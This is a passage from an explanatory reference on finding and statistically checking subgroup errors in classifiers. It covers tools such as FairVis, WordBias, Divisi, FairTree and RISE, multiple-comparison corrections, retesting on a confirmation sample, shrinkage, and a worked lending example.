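Brushing all 3,675 subgroups at ten seconds each would take more than ten hours, and the analyst would have looked at only one type of error. Three values per attribute is also a simplification, since an axis for years in the job that runs from 0 to 20 in whole years allows 231 different ranges.

In practice she would brush only the groups she suspects. Software can check all 3,675, but the groups would still be small. The classifier refuses 22.5% of good payers overall, so a subgroup with 44 good payers would have about ten refusals. Among thousands of such subgroups, some will appear to be treated worse just by chance, as the next section explains.

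### How FairVis suggests groups

FairVis groups similar people first, so it doesn't have to go through the combinations one by one. It turns every category into a column of zeros and ones and runs K-means, a clustering method. K-means starts with K centre points, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The user chooses K, and a smaller K gives larger, less specific groups. Cabrera and colleagues also tried methods that look for dense regions of any shape, but found that K-means worked better on data with many categories.

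A cluster has no rule that defines it, so the software has to describe it. For each feature, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how mixed the values are:

entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of the cluster's members with a given value, and the sum runs over all values. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy for sex is 0.08 in a cluster that is 99% male and 1 in an evenly mixed one. FairVis lists the features with the lowest entropy first, each with its most common value.

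This description can mislead when nearly everyone in the data shares a value. If 95% of all applicants were citizens, citizenship would have low entropy in most clusters, and the analyst might think it sets a group apart when the other groups are also mostly citizens. FairVis helps her check by overlaying the group's distribution on that of the whole dataset.

Next, the software calculates ten performance measures for each cluster, including the false negative rate and the false positive rate. The user sorts the clusters by the measure they care about and hides the smallest ones. The clustering doesn't use the classifier's errors, so the same clusters work for every measure. But this also means a badly treated group can end up inside a larger cluster. For example, if the classifier refuses half of a group of 60 good payers and 20% of the 180 other good payers in their cluster, the cluster's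 false negative rate is only 27.5%.

Once the user has picked a cluster, FairVis looks for similar ones. For each feature, it compares the two clusters' distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 (with base-2 logarithms) when they have no values in common. The distance between the clusters is the sum of these divergences over all features. If two very similar clusters have very different error rates, the few features on which they differ are worth examining. If their error rates are equally bad, the problem may affect a wider group.

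This distance works poorly for groups the user has defined by exact values, because each feature then either matches or doesn't. For these groups, FairVis changes one or two values and looks for the most surprising differences in performance.

### What FairVis found in two datasets

Cabrera and colleagues demonstrate the steps in two scenarios with an imaginary analyst and real data. The first uses records that the news organisation ProPublica collected about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. A score above 4 counts as a prediction that the person will be arrested again within two years. The analyst first groups defendants by sex and race, and accuracy ranges from around 50% to 100% across the groups. African-American men have the highest false positive rate, 43%, against an average of about 29%. They also have a higher base rate than Caucasian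 men, almost 60% compared with just over 40%.

She then sorts the suggested clusters by false positive rate. The first few consist mostly of African-American men, a group she already knew about. The fifth has 249 people, mainly Caucasian women with a felony charge, and its false positive rate is 39%. About 137 of them were not arrested again, and COMPAS wrongly flagged about 53 of those. At the average rate it would have flagged 40. A difference of 13 people in one of many clusters is a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of bias.

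The second scenario uses census records and a neural network that predicts with 85% accuracy whether someone earns less than $50,000. The suggested cluster with the lowest accuracy, about 71%, consists mainly of married women, although the network is almost ten points more accurate for women overall than for men. An analyst who compared only the sexes would probably look for problems among the men instead. The analyst in the scenario then checks similar groups, and the worst is a set of married women whom the census lists as a child in the household, but it has only 44 members.

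Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing groups because it depends on the base rate. If 95% of a group have the same label, a classifier that gives everyone that label is 95% accurate. In this scenario, the network was more accurate for women but had higher recall for men. Cabrera and colleagues did not test whether the clusters match the groups that users consider important.

### WordBias: brushing as the search tool

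FairVis searches for groups before the analyst opens the plots. In *WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021), the analyst searches by brushing a parallel coordinates plot. The tool examines word embeddings rather than a classifier. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called its vector, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Translation programs and text classifiers are often built on embeddings. An embedding makes no decisions and has no true labels, so WordBias can't show error rates, but it can show that a word's vector is closer to one group's words than to another's.

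Each axis stands for a pair of groups, such as male and female, and each line is a word. To place a word w on an axis, the software uses this score:

score(w) = distance(w, g1) − distance(w, g2)

The vector g1 is the average of the vectors for words that represent the first group, such as "he", "son" and "father", and g2 is the corresponding average for the second group. The distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. If a word is at a distance of 0.70 from the male vector and 0.78 from the female one, its score is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08, which puts it on the male side.

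The scores depend on the words chosen to define each axis. The gender axis uses 20 male words and 19 female ones. The age axis uses ten first names for each end, and the young names include Arthur while the old names include Amy. Ghai and colleagues took the lists from earlier research and acknowledge that there is no objective way to choose them.

Raw scores are hard to compare across axes because they spread more widely on some axes than on others. The user can switch to percentiles, which rank each word among the words on its side of the axis. A word at 0.8 on the male side leans male at least as strongly as 80% of the male-leaning words. Percentiles don't show how much the values differ, so a word with a negligible lean can still rank high. The tool's creators therefore advise switching between the scales.

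To find the words for a combination of groups, the user brushes one end of several axes. Ghai and colleagues did this with a vocabulary of 50,000 common words and an embedding that Google had trained on news articles. They selected words in the top quarter of each brushed end and printed between 14 and 21 for each combination. Here are some of them:

| Ends brushed | Some of the words returned |
|---|---|
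| Black, Muslim, male | gun, assassination, thugs, looter, dictators |
| Poor, young, Black | disaster, hunger, uprising, evictions |
| Rich, old, white | castle, golfing, aristocratic, desserts |
| Young, Christian, male | career, brilliant, heroes, fearless |
| Poor, female | eviction, brothels, witchcraft, homelessness |

The lists look like familiar stereotypes. The plot suits this task well because a word's line shows all its associations at once, and a user can add an axis, such as political orientation, by typing in two lists of words. Five university researchers who saw a demonstration found the tool intuitive, though some called it overwhelming at first. The researchers did not test whether the associations it showed were real.

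### How many words chance returns

A brush on three axes returns words even when the axes have nothing to do with each other. Take 20,000 words that split evenly on each axis, so that 10,000 lean towards each end. The top quarter of one end holds 2,500 words, or one eighth of the vocabulary. If the three axes are unrelated, the brushes together select

20,000 × 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8 ≈ 39 words.

Under the same assumptions, the 50,000 words in WordBias would give about 98 words. Brushing two axes, as in "poor, female", would give about 780. A list of words is therefore not evidence that the embedding links those groups.

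The themes in the lists are better evidence, because random words would not share a theme. But Ghai and colleagues present their lists as some of the more striking results, and a person who picks 17 words out of 98 can often produce a theme. A fairer test would fix the words before brushing. Suppose an analyst listed 64 words about extremism, then brushed the top quarter of the male and Muslim ends. If the axes were unrelated to each other and to extremism, about one of the 64 words would fall inside both brushes. Ten would be hard to explain by chance. WordBias has ready-made word sets for this, and in the researchers' example, brushing those two ends with the extremism set returned "terrorist", "bomb" and "aggression". The researchers do not report how many words the set contained or how many of them it returned.

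A count far above 39 could come from a link between two of the axes, without any special association for the combination of all three. If two axes ranked the words identically, the brush on one of them would remove nothing, and about 312 words would be selected. One of the interviewed researchers warned that race and economic status may be correlated, which could raise the count for "poor, young, Black".

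The brushes also miss some associations. Ghai and colleagues give the example of "hair weaves", which people associate with Black women but not strongly with Black people or with women in general, so a brush on both axes leaves it out. Because each axis has only two ends, the tool also places the word "asian" on the white side of the race axis.

### Divisi: searching through rules

Divisi, the tool by Sivaraman and colleagues used on language-model prompts in an earlier section, returns groups as rules. An analyst can reproduce a rule exactly with brushes, which she can't do with a K-means cluster. Divisi checks only some of the possible rules because there are so many. With 100 features that have two values each, there are more than 1.3 million rules of up to three features.

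The search picks 100 rows at random by default and looks only at rules that match at least one of them. For each row, it scores every rule with one feature, keeps the best 50, and extends each one with the row's other values, one at a time. It repeats this step to build rules with three features. It drops any rule that covers less than 1% of the data.

Sampling works because a rule that covers many cases is likely to match one of the sampled rows. The chance that 100 rows include at least one from a given group is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the group's share of the data. For a group with 5% of the cases it is over 99%, and for one with 1% it is about 63%, however large the dataset is. The user can also sample only rows the classifier got wrong. If the 1% group has 4% of the errors, its chance rises to about 98%.

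The step that keeps 50 rules can lose some patterns. In the earlier toy model that accepts two high or two low inputs, neither input has any effect alone. Among thousands of features, the software could discard both inputs in the first round, before testing them together.

Divisi's first rule on census records of 48,842 people was "married to a civilian, with no capital gains or losses". It covers 38% of the people, and the income classifier is wrong about 25.3% of them, compared with 11.6% overall, so the group accounts for about 83% of all errors. FairVis suggested married women as the problem group in a scenario that used a different classifier but data from the same census source. Divisi's rule suggests that the difficulty may extend to married people of both sexes.

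The user ranks the rules by weighting several scores, such as the error rate, the group's share of all errors, its size and the simplicity of the rule. The list reorders at once when the weights change. Another score divides a rule's rate by the highest rate among its simpler versions. For the two word groups in the earlier example on prompts, this ratio is only 1.05 (84% divided by 80%), so the second condition adds little.

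Many rules describe nearly the same people, as "married" and "husband" do. Divisi shows this overlap on a map that places similar cases near each other and merges neighbours into bubbles. The border of each bubble has a colour for every selected rule that covers it, so an analyst can see which rules overlap and which errors no selected rule covers.

Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists use Divisi for about an hour each on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. The participants looked first for groups with many dissatisfied passengers, then for groups on which a classifier with a 4.8% error rate made more mistakes. Four had expected flight delays to matter, but delays rarely appeared in the rules. One participant wrote a rule for long delays to check his own expectation. Nine used the map, and one of them cut five rules down to three that covered the same people.

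Five participants wondered whether some features appeared by chance or through spurious correlations. Divisi finds its rules on one part of the data and displays their rates on another, which helps. But users reorder and edit the rules while looking at the second part, so they start searching it too. The study did not compare Divisi with another tool, so it shows that data scientists could use Divisi, but not that they found more with it.

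### Statistical tests and sorted errors

FairVis and Divisi both treat features as categories, so someone has to cut income or age into bins first. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this. It starts from each case's residual, the prediction minus the true value. The refused applicant from the first section scored 0.40 and would have repaid, so the residual is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60.

To test a column such as debt, FairTree sorts the cases by debt, subtracts the overall average residual from each case's residual, and keeps a running total of the results. If the errors are unrelated to debt, the total fluctuates around zero. If the classifier's scores are too high for people with small debts and too low for people with large debts, the total climbs and then falls back.

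Suppose there are 400 applicants, and the mean residual of the half with the lowest debts is 0.1 above the overall mean. The running total peaks at 200 × 0.1 = 20. FairTree divides this peak by the standard deviation of the residuals times the square root of the number of cases. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the result is 20 / (0.5 × 20) = 2.0. In large samples, a column unrelated to the errors would exceed 1.36 only 5% of the time, so FairTree reports a difference and splits the applicants at the peak. It then tests every column again within each part, using a stricter limit to allow for the number of tests.

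A second test does the same with squared residuals to find groups whose predictions are erratic but not too high or too low on average. Debelak calls the first kind of difference "bias" and the second "variance", a narrower use of "bias" than elsewhere in this reference. He also offers a version of FairTree that shuffles the group memberships 5,000 times to see what differences arise by chance.

He compared the methods on simulated data. In one setting, 500 cases formed two equal groups whose average residuals differed by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The running-total test detected a difference in 93.5% of the simulations and the shuffling test in 9%. Their false alarm rates were 3.1% and 4%, respectively. SliceLine, which *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes as a tool that uses linear algebra to list candidate groups at scale, found nothing at its default setting. A looser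 setting detected 34% of the differences but raised false alarms 26% of the time.

The running-total test still often missed small groups. With a difference of 0.25, it detected a group of 100 among 500 cases 91% of the time, but a group of 50 only 32% of the time. It also sometimes identified the wrong column as the cause. When the true cause was the essay topic and boys and girls tended to choose different topics, the test always detected a problem but identified the right column in only 66% of the simulations.

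Debelak also altered an income classifier's predictions for people under 25 to see whether the tests would detect the change. They did when he used exact ages. When he grouped the ages by decade, FairTree placed the change at 35 instead of 25. An analyst who sorts applicants into low, middle and high debt also risks misplacing the point where the classifier's behavior changes.

*RISE* (Chen and Grant, 2026) plots the same residuals. The software sorts them from lowest to highest within each group and draws each group as a curve, usually S-shaped. A curve close to zero means accurate predictions, and a gap between two groups' curves means the classifier errs differently on them. Horizontal lines mark each group's median, and symbols mark the two "knees" where the curve turns from small errors to large ones. If one group's knee comes earlier, large errors affect a larger share of that group.

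The RISE plot shows where in the range of errors two groups differ, which a single rate can't show. The accompanying scores are less useful. One is 1 minus half the difference between the two medians, so a difference of 0.1, which could matter to a lender, still gives 0.95 out of 1. In a comparison of three models on driving data, the researchers describe one model's curves as closest to the ideal, but it scores worst of the three on both of their measures of the distance between the knees. The model with the best scores is right only 48.9% of the time. RISE also compares only groups the user has already chosen, so it belongs with the first step of the search, alongside the table of named groups.

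### What each approach misses

Automated search can find groups that no column in the data records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups defined by recorded details such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray, and differed by only one point between men and women. Across 15 clusters formed by software, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92.

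The range is wider partly because the clustering used the classifier's own scores as well as a general image model's description of each X-ray. The cluster with 0.61 consists of X-rays that the classifier had scored highly. It found 98% of the enlarged hearts there, but also called almost every normal heart enlarged. Brushing the top of the score axis would have selected many of the same images.

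Another cluster, with an accuracy of 0.76, was more informative. Bissoto and colleagues kept seeing pacemakers in its images. Only 200 of the 22,281 test images had labels for pacemakers, so an analyst would have had very few labelled images to brush. In a separate test, the researchers planted two artificial marks in the X-rays, and the software separated all four combinations of the marks without being told about them. But they could not fully describe several clusters in the real data, which makes those clusters hard to act on. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that people can name the wrong weakness even when a cluster seems to have an obvious theme.

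Brushing has the advantage when the search ranks groups by the wrong kind of error. Suppose 60% of the people in each of two groups would repay. In the first group, the classifier refuses 20% of the good payers and accepts 30% of the bad ones. In the second, it refuses 30% of the good payers and accepts 15% of the bad ones. It is wrong about 24% of the people in each group, so a search by overall error would rank them equally. An analyst who has brushed "would repay" immediately sees the refusal rates of 20% and 30%. FairVis and Divisi can also rank groups by a particular type of error, but only if the user asks for it.

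With an angular brush, an analyst can also select applicants by a relation between columns, such as those to whom one classifier gives a much higher score than another. A search over binned columns has no rule for this group unless someone first adds the difference as a column. The *Boxer* researchers looked for errors near 1642 because they knew that language changes gradually. A search that grouped the documents by century would have mixed those years with decades of easier ones. If Divisi reports that the classifier treats applicants with high debts worse, the lender's analyst can then put a brush where the rule begins and slide its edge to see whether the refusals start there or the binning misplaced the limit.

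## Checking whether a pattern is chance

Any sample of applicants contains clumps of errors that would not appear in another sample, so an analyst who slides a brush for long enough will find a range where the classifier looks worse. The lender's analyst has two findings to check. The first is the gap between the groups, which she planned to examine before she drew any plots. The classifier refuses 20% of the 900 good payers in group A and 30% of the 300 in group B. She found the second by brushing. When she selected a range of debts and a range of years in the job, 20 good payers remained, and the classifier had refused nine of them (45%), twice the 22.5% rate for all good payers.

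### How far a rate can stray by luck

The standard error of a rate measures how much it typically varies between samples of the same size. For a rate p among n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.3 points for group A and 2.6 points for group B. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

√(0.2 × 0.8/900 + 0.3 × 0.7/300) ≈ 0.03, or about 3 points

The gap of 10 points is about 3.4 times its standard error, a ratio called z. If the classifier refused good payers from both groups at the same rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 0.07% of samples, which is a p-value of 0.0007. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the analyst can be fairly sure that a gap exists but not sure how large it is.

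With only 20 people, she can add up the exact chances of 9, 10, 11 and so on up to 20 refusals when the true rate is 22.5%. The total is 0.021. (It rises to about 0.03 if she also counts equally unlikely low results.) For the interval, she can use Wilson's method, which keeps every true rate q that satisfies

|0.45 − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/20)

The result ranges from roughly 26% to 66%, so the classifier may reject these people only slightly more often than others, or it may reject most of them.

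Many programs use the simpler Wald interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for small groups. If the classifier had refused none of ten good payers, the Wald interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if there were no doubt, while Wilson's would run from 0% to 28%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of disagreement between clinical models, found in simulations that Wald intervals contained the true value less often than they should. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance in many small groups, switches to a different method for AUC intervals when a group has 50 or fewer cases.

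### Forty looks

A p-value of 0.02 would be fair evidence if the analyst had looked at one subgroup. Suppose instead that she makes 40 independent brushes, and that the classifier refuses 22.5% of good payers in every one of them. The chance that at least one brush gives a result as extreme as hers is

1 − (1 − 0.0214)^40 ≈ 58%

Looking at more patterns makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem. The smallest of 40 p-values from pure noise is about 0.024 on average, so her subgroup is about as striking as the most extreme of 40 chance results.

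Brushes that share many of the same people are not independent, so 40 positions of one sliding brush usually carry less risk of at least one false result than 40 separate groups. But overlap does not change the average number of false results. Testing the 3,240 three-attribute subgroups counted earlier at the 5% level would flag up to about 160 by chance.

The problem can arise even if the analyst runs only one test. Suppose she notices many refused lines at debts above 40%, brushes that range and tests it. Had the lines been dense around 25%, she would have tested that range instead, so her choice of test depended on the data. Pu and Kay's *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* takes its title from the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who compared such choices to paths in a garden. Pu and Kay define the forking paths problem as unaddressed flexibility in an analysis that leads to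 unreliable conclusions, and count multiple comparisons as one form of the problem.

Analysts' choices can change a result a great deal. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to ask whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly fewer cards, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds. Balaji and colleagues built their software because AI agents can now produce hundreds of complete analyses of one dataset. If the lender's analyst asks an agent to look for badly treated groups, the agent's unsuccessful attempts also count as looks at the data.

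Some uses of a plot do not involve this risk. Pu and Kay distinguish between tasks that generalise from a sample to a population and tasks that only retrieve something from the data, such as finding a house to buy. If the lender wanted to offer loans to the nine good payers the classifier refused, it would not matter whether chance had put them in the same range. It would matter if the lender wanted to predict how the classifier will treat similar applicants.

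### How often people report noise

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people mistake noise for a finding. The researchers used invented records about a shop's customers or people's sleep, and knew which patterns in them were real. They gave 28 students who had taken introductory statistics up to 15 minutes each to explore 300 or 1,000 of these records. The students could brush and filter linked charts, and the researchers asked them to write down "any reliable observations".

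Over 60% of the insights the students reported were false. According to *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, they reported 155 insights. Their claims that a pattern existed were false 74% of the time on average, but their claims that there was no pattern were almost always right. Accuracy was not significantly better with the larger datasets.

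The shop data had 12 columns, which form 66 pairs, and only six of those pairs were truly related. A student who picked pairs at random would have been wrong 91% of the time. An analyst with the same skill would make fewer false claims in data with more real patterns, so the 74% does not carry over directly to other data.

In *Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis* (Battle and Heer, 2019), by contrast, 27 users of the charting program Tableau answered questions about three datasets and got over 80% right on focused tasks with measurable answers. One question asked which of four parts of an aircraft appeared to get damaged most. A person can answer that by reading the chart correctly, without judging whether the pattern would recur in other data. In Pu and Kay's terms, it is closer to retrieval than to generalisation. The two studies therefore measured different mistakes, and an analyst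 can be good at reading charts and still report patterns that are only noise. Battle and Heer suggested another difference, that their participants were more skilled with data.

Neither study rewarded caution, so participants had little reason to hold back doubtful claims. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) paid 180 people according to their decisions. Each person saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at once. Each graph showed the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in one sales region. Participants had to mark the regions whose average profit was above zero. About 70% of the regions were not profitable by this measure. Marking a profitable region earned 50 points, and marking an unprofitable one lost 150. Leaving a profitable region unmarked lost 40, and leaving an unprofitable one unmarked earned 10.

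A third of the participants saw only the stores' profits as points, a third saw the mean with a 50% interval, and the rest saw a curve showing how likely each value of the mean was. The researchers compared the participants with a program that tested each region separately without correcting for the number of graphs.

| What people saw | Scored worse than the uncorrected tests | Finished with more points gained than lost |
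|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 80% | 0% |
| Mean and interval | 48% | 23% |
| Density curve | 35% | 32% |

The average person who saw raw points also made more false discoveries than the uncorrected tests. Of the regions that people marked as profitable, 39% were false discoveries with intervals and 34% with density curves. Both rates were lower than that of the uncorrected tests, but higher than the 25% that the payments were designed to encourage.

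Most people shown raw points counted the dots above and below zero, ignoring how far away the dots were. Even with better displays, people did not become stricter when they had more graphs to judge, and only two of the 180 described adjusting for this. They also saw their total score after every round, and some grew more cautious as they lost points, but a lender's analyst rarely gets such quick feedback. The experiment supports drawing an interval on every error rate in a linked view, but the analyst still has to correct for the number of graphs herself.

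### Log every brush

To correct for the looks, the analyst has to know how many there were. For each one, she writes down:

1. the ranges she brushed and the error she was measuring
2. the number of people who could have suffered that error, and the number who did
3. the p-value, even if the result was dull
4. whether she had planned the comparison before she saw the data

What counts as a look is less obvious. In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, Zhao and colleagues propose default rules for AWARE, a program that keeps the log automatically. Under these rules, a chart of all the data is not a test, but a filtered chart tests whether the filter changes the distribution. Two charts side by side with opposite filters, such as high and low earners, become a single test of the difference between them. The user can change or delete any of these tests.

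Pu and Kay report that the researchers Hullman and Heer have objected to these strict rules because an analyst may only be getting to know the data. Zhao and colleagues reply, in effect, that users in their studies treated even slight differences between charts as insights and chose their next step accordingly. A workable rule is for the lender's analyst to log any look whose result she would have reported if it had come out differently.

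Software has trouble applying such a rule because it has no record of the user's comparisons. Zgraggen trained a simple classifier to sort participants' spoken claims into five types, such as a correlation or a difference in means. It was right 68% of the time.

Sliding the edge of a brush until the error rate peaks means looking at the data many times, once for each position. Debelak's running-total test, described in the previous section, avoids this by testing a whole numeric column at once. If a column has several unordered categories, such as occupations, his method ranks them by their errors in half the data and runs the test on the other half, so that the same errors aren't used for both.

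### Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those the analyst keeps. She applies it to the log as follows:

1. Choose the false discovery rate she will accept, such as 5%.
2. Sort the p-values of all m looks from smallest to largest.
3. Give the look at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k/m.
4. Find the lowest row in the list whose p-value is within its limit, and keep that look and every look above it.

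Suppose that the log has 40 looks, including the comparison of groups A and B, and that the third-smallest p-value is 0.06.

| Rank | Look | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap between groups A and B | 0.0007 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | Brushed subgroup, 9 of 20 refused | 0.0214 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Another brush | 0.06 | 0.00375 |

If the other 37 p-values also exceed their limits, only the gap between the groups survives. The brushed subgroup would have survived if at least 17 other looks had produced smaller p-values, because its limit at rank 18 would have been 0.0225. With that many strong results in the log, one more at 0.02 would add little to the share of false ones.

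The older Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false result. It divides 0.05 by the number of looks and uses the result, here 0.00125, as the limit for every look. It gives the same verdict on the two findings, but it keeps fewer results when many are real. Zgraggen considers it suitable where a false result would have serious consequences, as in medical trials.

Benjamini–Hochberg needs the complete list of p-values, which is a drawback during exploration. If the brushed subgroup had been the best of two looks, its limit would have been 0.025 and the analyst would have kept it. A third, uninteresting look would have lowered the limit to 0.0167 and forced her to withdraw the subgroup. Zhao and colleagues therefore adapt alpha-investing, which gives the analyst a budget of permitted error. Each test uses some of the budget, and a significant result adds some back. Decisions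 stay final, but an analyst who uses much of the budget on idle questions early on may have too little left for a good question later.

### Retest on the confirmation sample

The analyst can now turn to the confirmation sample:

1. Before opening it, she writes down the exact ranges, the error measure, the expected direction and the test.
2. She applies the same brush to the new applicants, once.
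3. If she retests several patterns, she corrects for that number and not for the 40 looks that came before.
4. She reports the error rate from the confirmation sample.

The last step matters because she picked out the subgroup for its high rate. If the classifier really refuses 22.5% of such good payers, the new rate will average 22.5%, not 45%. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), intervals can understate the uncertainty when the same observations are used both to find a group and to measure it. The interval of 26% to 66% has this fault because it comes from the observations in which she found the subgroup.

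A retest's chance of detecting a real difference depends on the number of people in it. If the confirmation sample also has 2,000 applicants in the same proportions and the true gap between the groups is 10 points, she has about a 92% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If the brushed range again contains 20 good payers, she would need at least nine refusals to reach that level. This happens 59% of the time if the true refusal rate is 45%, but only 24% of the time if it is 35%. So a failed retest of the subgroup would not rule out bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 35%, she would need about 75 good payers in the range.

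Zgraggen and colleagues tried these remedies on the students' claims, using Benjamini–Hochberg each time. When they tested the claims on the data the students had explored, 11% of the claims that passed were still false, on average. With newly generated data, the figure was about 5%. They got nearly the same result without new data by also counting the 620 comparisons that students had made but not reported, four times as many as the reported insights.

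The researchers had to reconstruct the unreported comparisons from screen recordings, eye tracking and a second viewing of each session with the student. An analyst who logs each comparison as she makes it doesn't need to reconstruct them, but she will probably forget to log some, and her correction for multiple comparisons will then be too lenient.

### When strict correction hides harm

Correcting for multiple tests reduces the risk of falsely accusing the classifier's developers of bias, but it can also cause the analyst to miss real mistreatment. Under the Bonferroni limit of 0.00125, she would need 12 refusals among 20 good payers to report the subgroup. If the classifier truly refuses 45% of them, she has a 13% chance of seeing at least 12 refusals, compared with a 59% chance of seeing at least the nine that an uncorrected test requires. Small groups are affected most, because the same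 excess in the refusal rate gives a far smaller p-value in a large group.

Sarma and colleagues make a related point about their own payments, which punished false alarms most heavily. In other settings, they note, missing a real effect may cost far more than a false alarm. The costs can be turned into a threshold. An analyst should follow up a finding when the probability that it is real exceeds

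cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

where each cost is the difference between the right decision and the wrong one. With the payments in *Odds and Insights*, a false alarm costs 160 points and a miss costs 90, so a region is worth marking only if it is more than 64% likely to be profitable. For the lender, a false alarm might mean a few days of checking, while a miss leaves good payers without loans for years. If a miss is ten times as costly, the threshold is 9%.

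Whether the chance of a real problem in the brushed subgroup reaches 9% depends on how common real problems are, which no correction procedure estimates. Suppose that the classifier refuses 35% of good payers in a problem subgroup and 22.5% in any other. Nine refusals out of 20 are 7.7 times as likely in a problem subgroup. If one subgroup in ten has a problem, the chance that this one does is 46%, and the analyst should investigate. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 7%, and her time is better used elsewhere.

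Auditing only the overall error rate can also miss harm to small groups. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates how often audits would pass a system that may fail in at most 5% of cases. The system fails in 15% of cases from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the total, and in 2% of all other cases. An audit of 400 cases passes it 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it practically every time. The larger audit is more likely to miss the harm because it measures the overall failure rate more precisely, and that rate is 2.1%, within the limit. Only about four of the 400 cases come from the subgroup. An auditor would need a random sample of 31,200 cases to check the subgroup properly.

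Some recent methods adapt the test to the size of the group. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside a group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test. Otherwise, they start by treating every combination of rates as equally plausible, update this distribution with the counts and draw many combinations from it at random. Each draw gives a gap between the rates inside and outside the group, and they report a difference if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

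In the brushed subgroup, 9 were refused and 11 accepted, compared with 261 and 919 among the other good payers, so the small-group method applies. It puts the gap in refusal rates at roughly 3 to 44 percentage points and flags the subgroup. The method adjusts for group size but tests each group at the same 5% level, so the analyst would still have to correct for the other subgroups she examined.

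Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how large a group must be for a test to detect a disadvantage. If a classifier refuses 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six refusals. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 people, all of them refused. An auditor who finds "no significant difference" in a smaller group has learned nothing about that group, and should report that it was too small to test.

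One study compared its tests with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points, using 20 random splits each of the COMPAS and census income data. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule flagged a gap in about half the splits, while the study's test gave the same answer every time. For a large group in the census data, the fixed rule missed a difference that the test detected.

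Another approach is to estimate each group's rate more cautiously instead of deciding which groups pass. Pu and Kay suggest shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the group is small. One simple version adds imaginary people to every group. If the analyst adds 40 good payers, of whom the classifier refuses 22.5%, or nine, the estimates become:

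- brushed subgroup: (9 + 9)/(20 + 40) = 30%, down from 45%
- group B: (90 + 9)/(300 + 40) = 29%, down from 30%

Adding 40 people amounts to assuming that true rates typically differ between subgroups by six or seven points. A hierarchical model, the fuller version of the method, estimates that difference from all the subgroups together. Pu and Kay recommend showing the shrunken estimate beside the original one, but their paper doesn't test this on users.

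The best evidence for shrinkage comes from medicine. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which deals with 10 to 30 subgroups chosen in advance, cites trials that researchers ran twice with identical designs. In those trials, shrunken estimates could predict results better than standard ones. But estimates that are more accurate on average can still be wrong for a particular group. If the classifier actually refuses 45% of the good payers in the brushed range, a shrunken estimate of 30% is too low, which favours the lender.

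The analyst can avoid much of this conflict by using a loose standard to choose what to retest and a strict one to choose what to report. She can report the gap between groups A and B now, with its interval. She should retest the brushed subgroup on the confirmation sample. If that sample has far fewer than 75 good payers in the range, the lender should collect more cases before deciding whether the classifier is at fault.

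## Finding out why a gap exists

Suppose the classifier refuses 20% of the good payers in group A and 30% of those in group B, and this gap, which was too large to blame on chance, appears again in the confirmation sample. The classifier never uses the group column, so the gap must come from differences in income, debt or years in the job between the two groups' good payers.

### Splitting the gap by time in the job

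She selects the good payers and splits them by tenure, the time they have held their current job, at three years.

| Good payers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Short tenure | 180 | 180 |
| Short tenure, refused | 72 (40%) | 72 (40%) |
| Long tenure | 720 | 120 |
| Long tenure, refused | 108 (15%) | 18 (15%) |
| All | 900 | 300 |
| All, refused | 180 (20%) | 90 (30%) |

Among people with short tenure, the classifier refuses the same share of both groups, and the same is true of people with long tenure. The totals differ because 60% of B's good payers have short tenure, compared with 20% of A's:

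gap = (60% − 20%) × (40% − 15%) = 10 points

A gap that arises in this way is a mix effect, which can even reverse a comparison. If the classifier refused 38% of B's short-tenure good payers and 14% of the long-tenure ones, it would refuse B slightly less often than A in both rows, yet it would still refuse 28% of B's good payers overall, against 20% of A's. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

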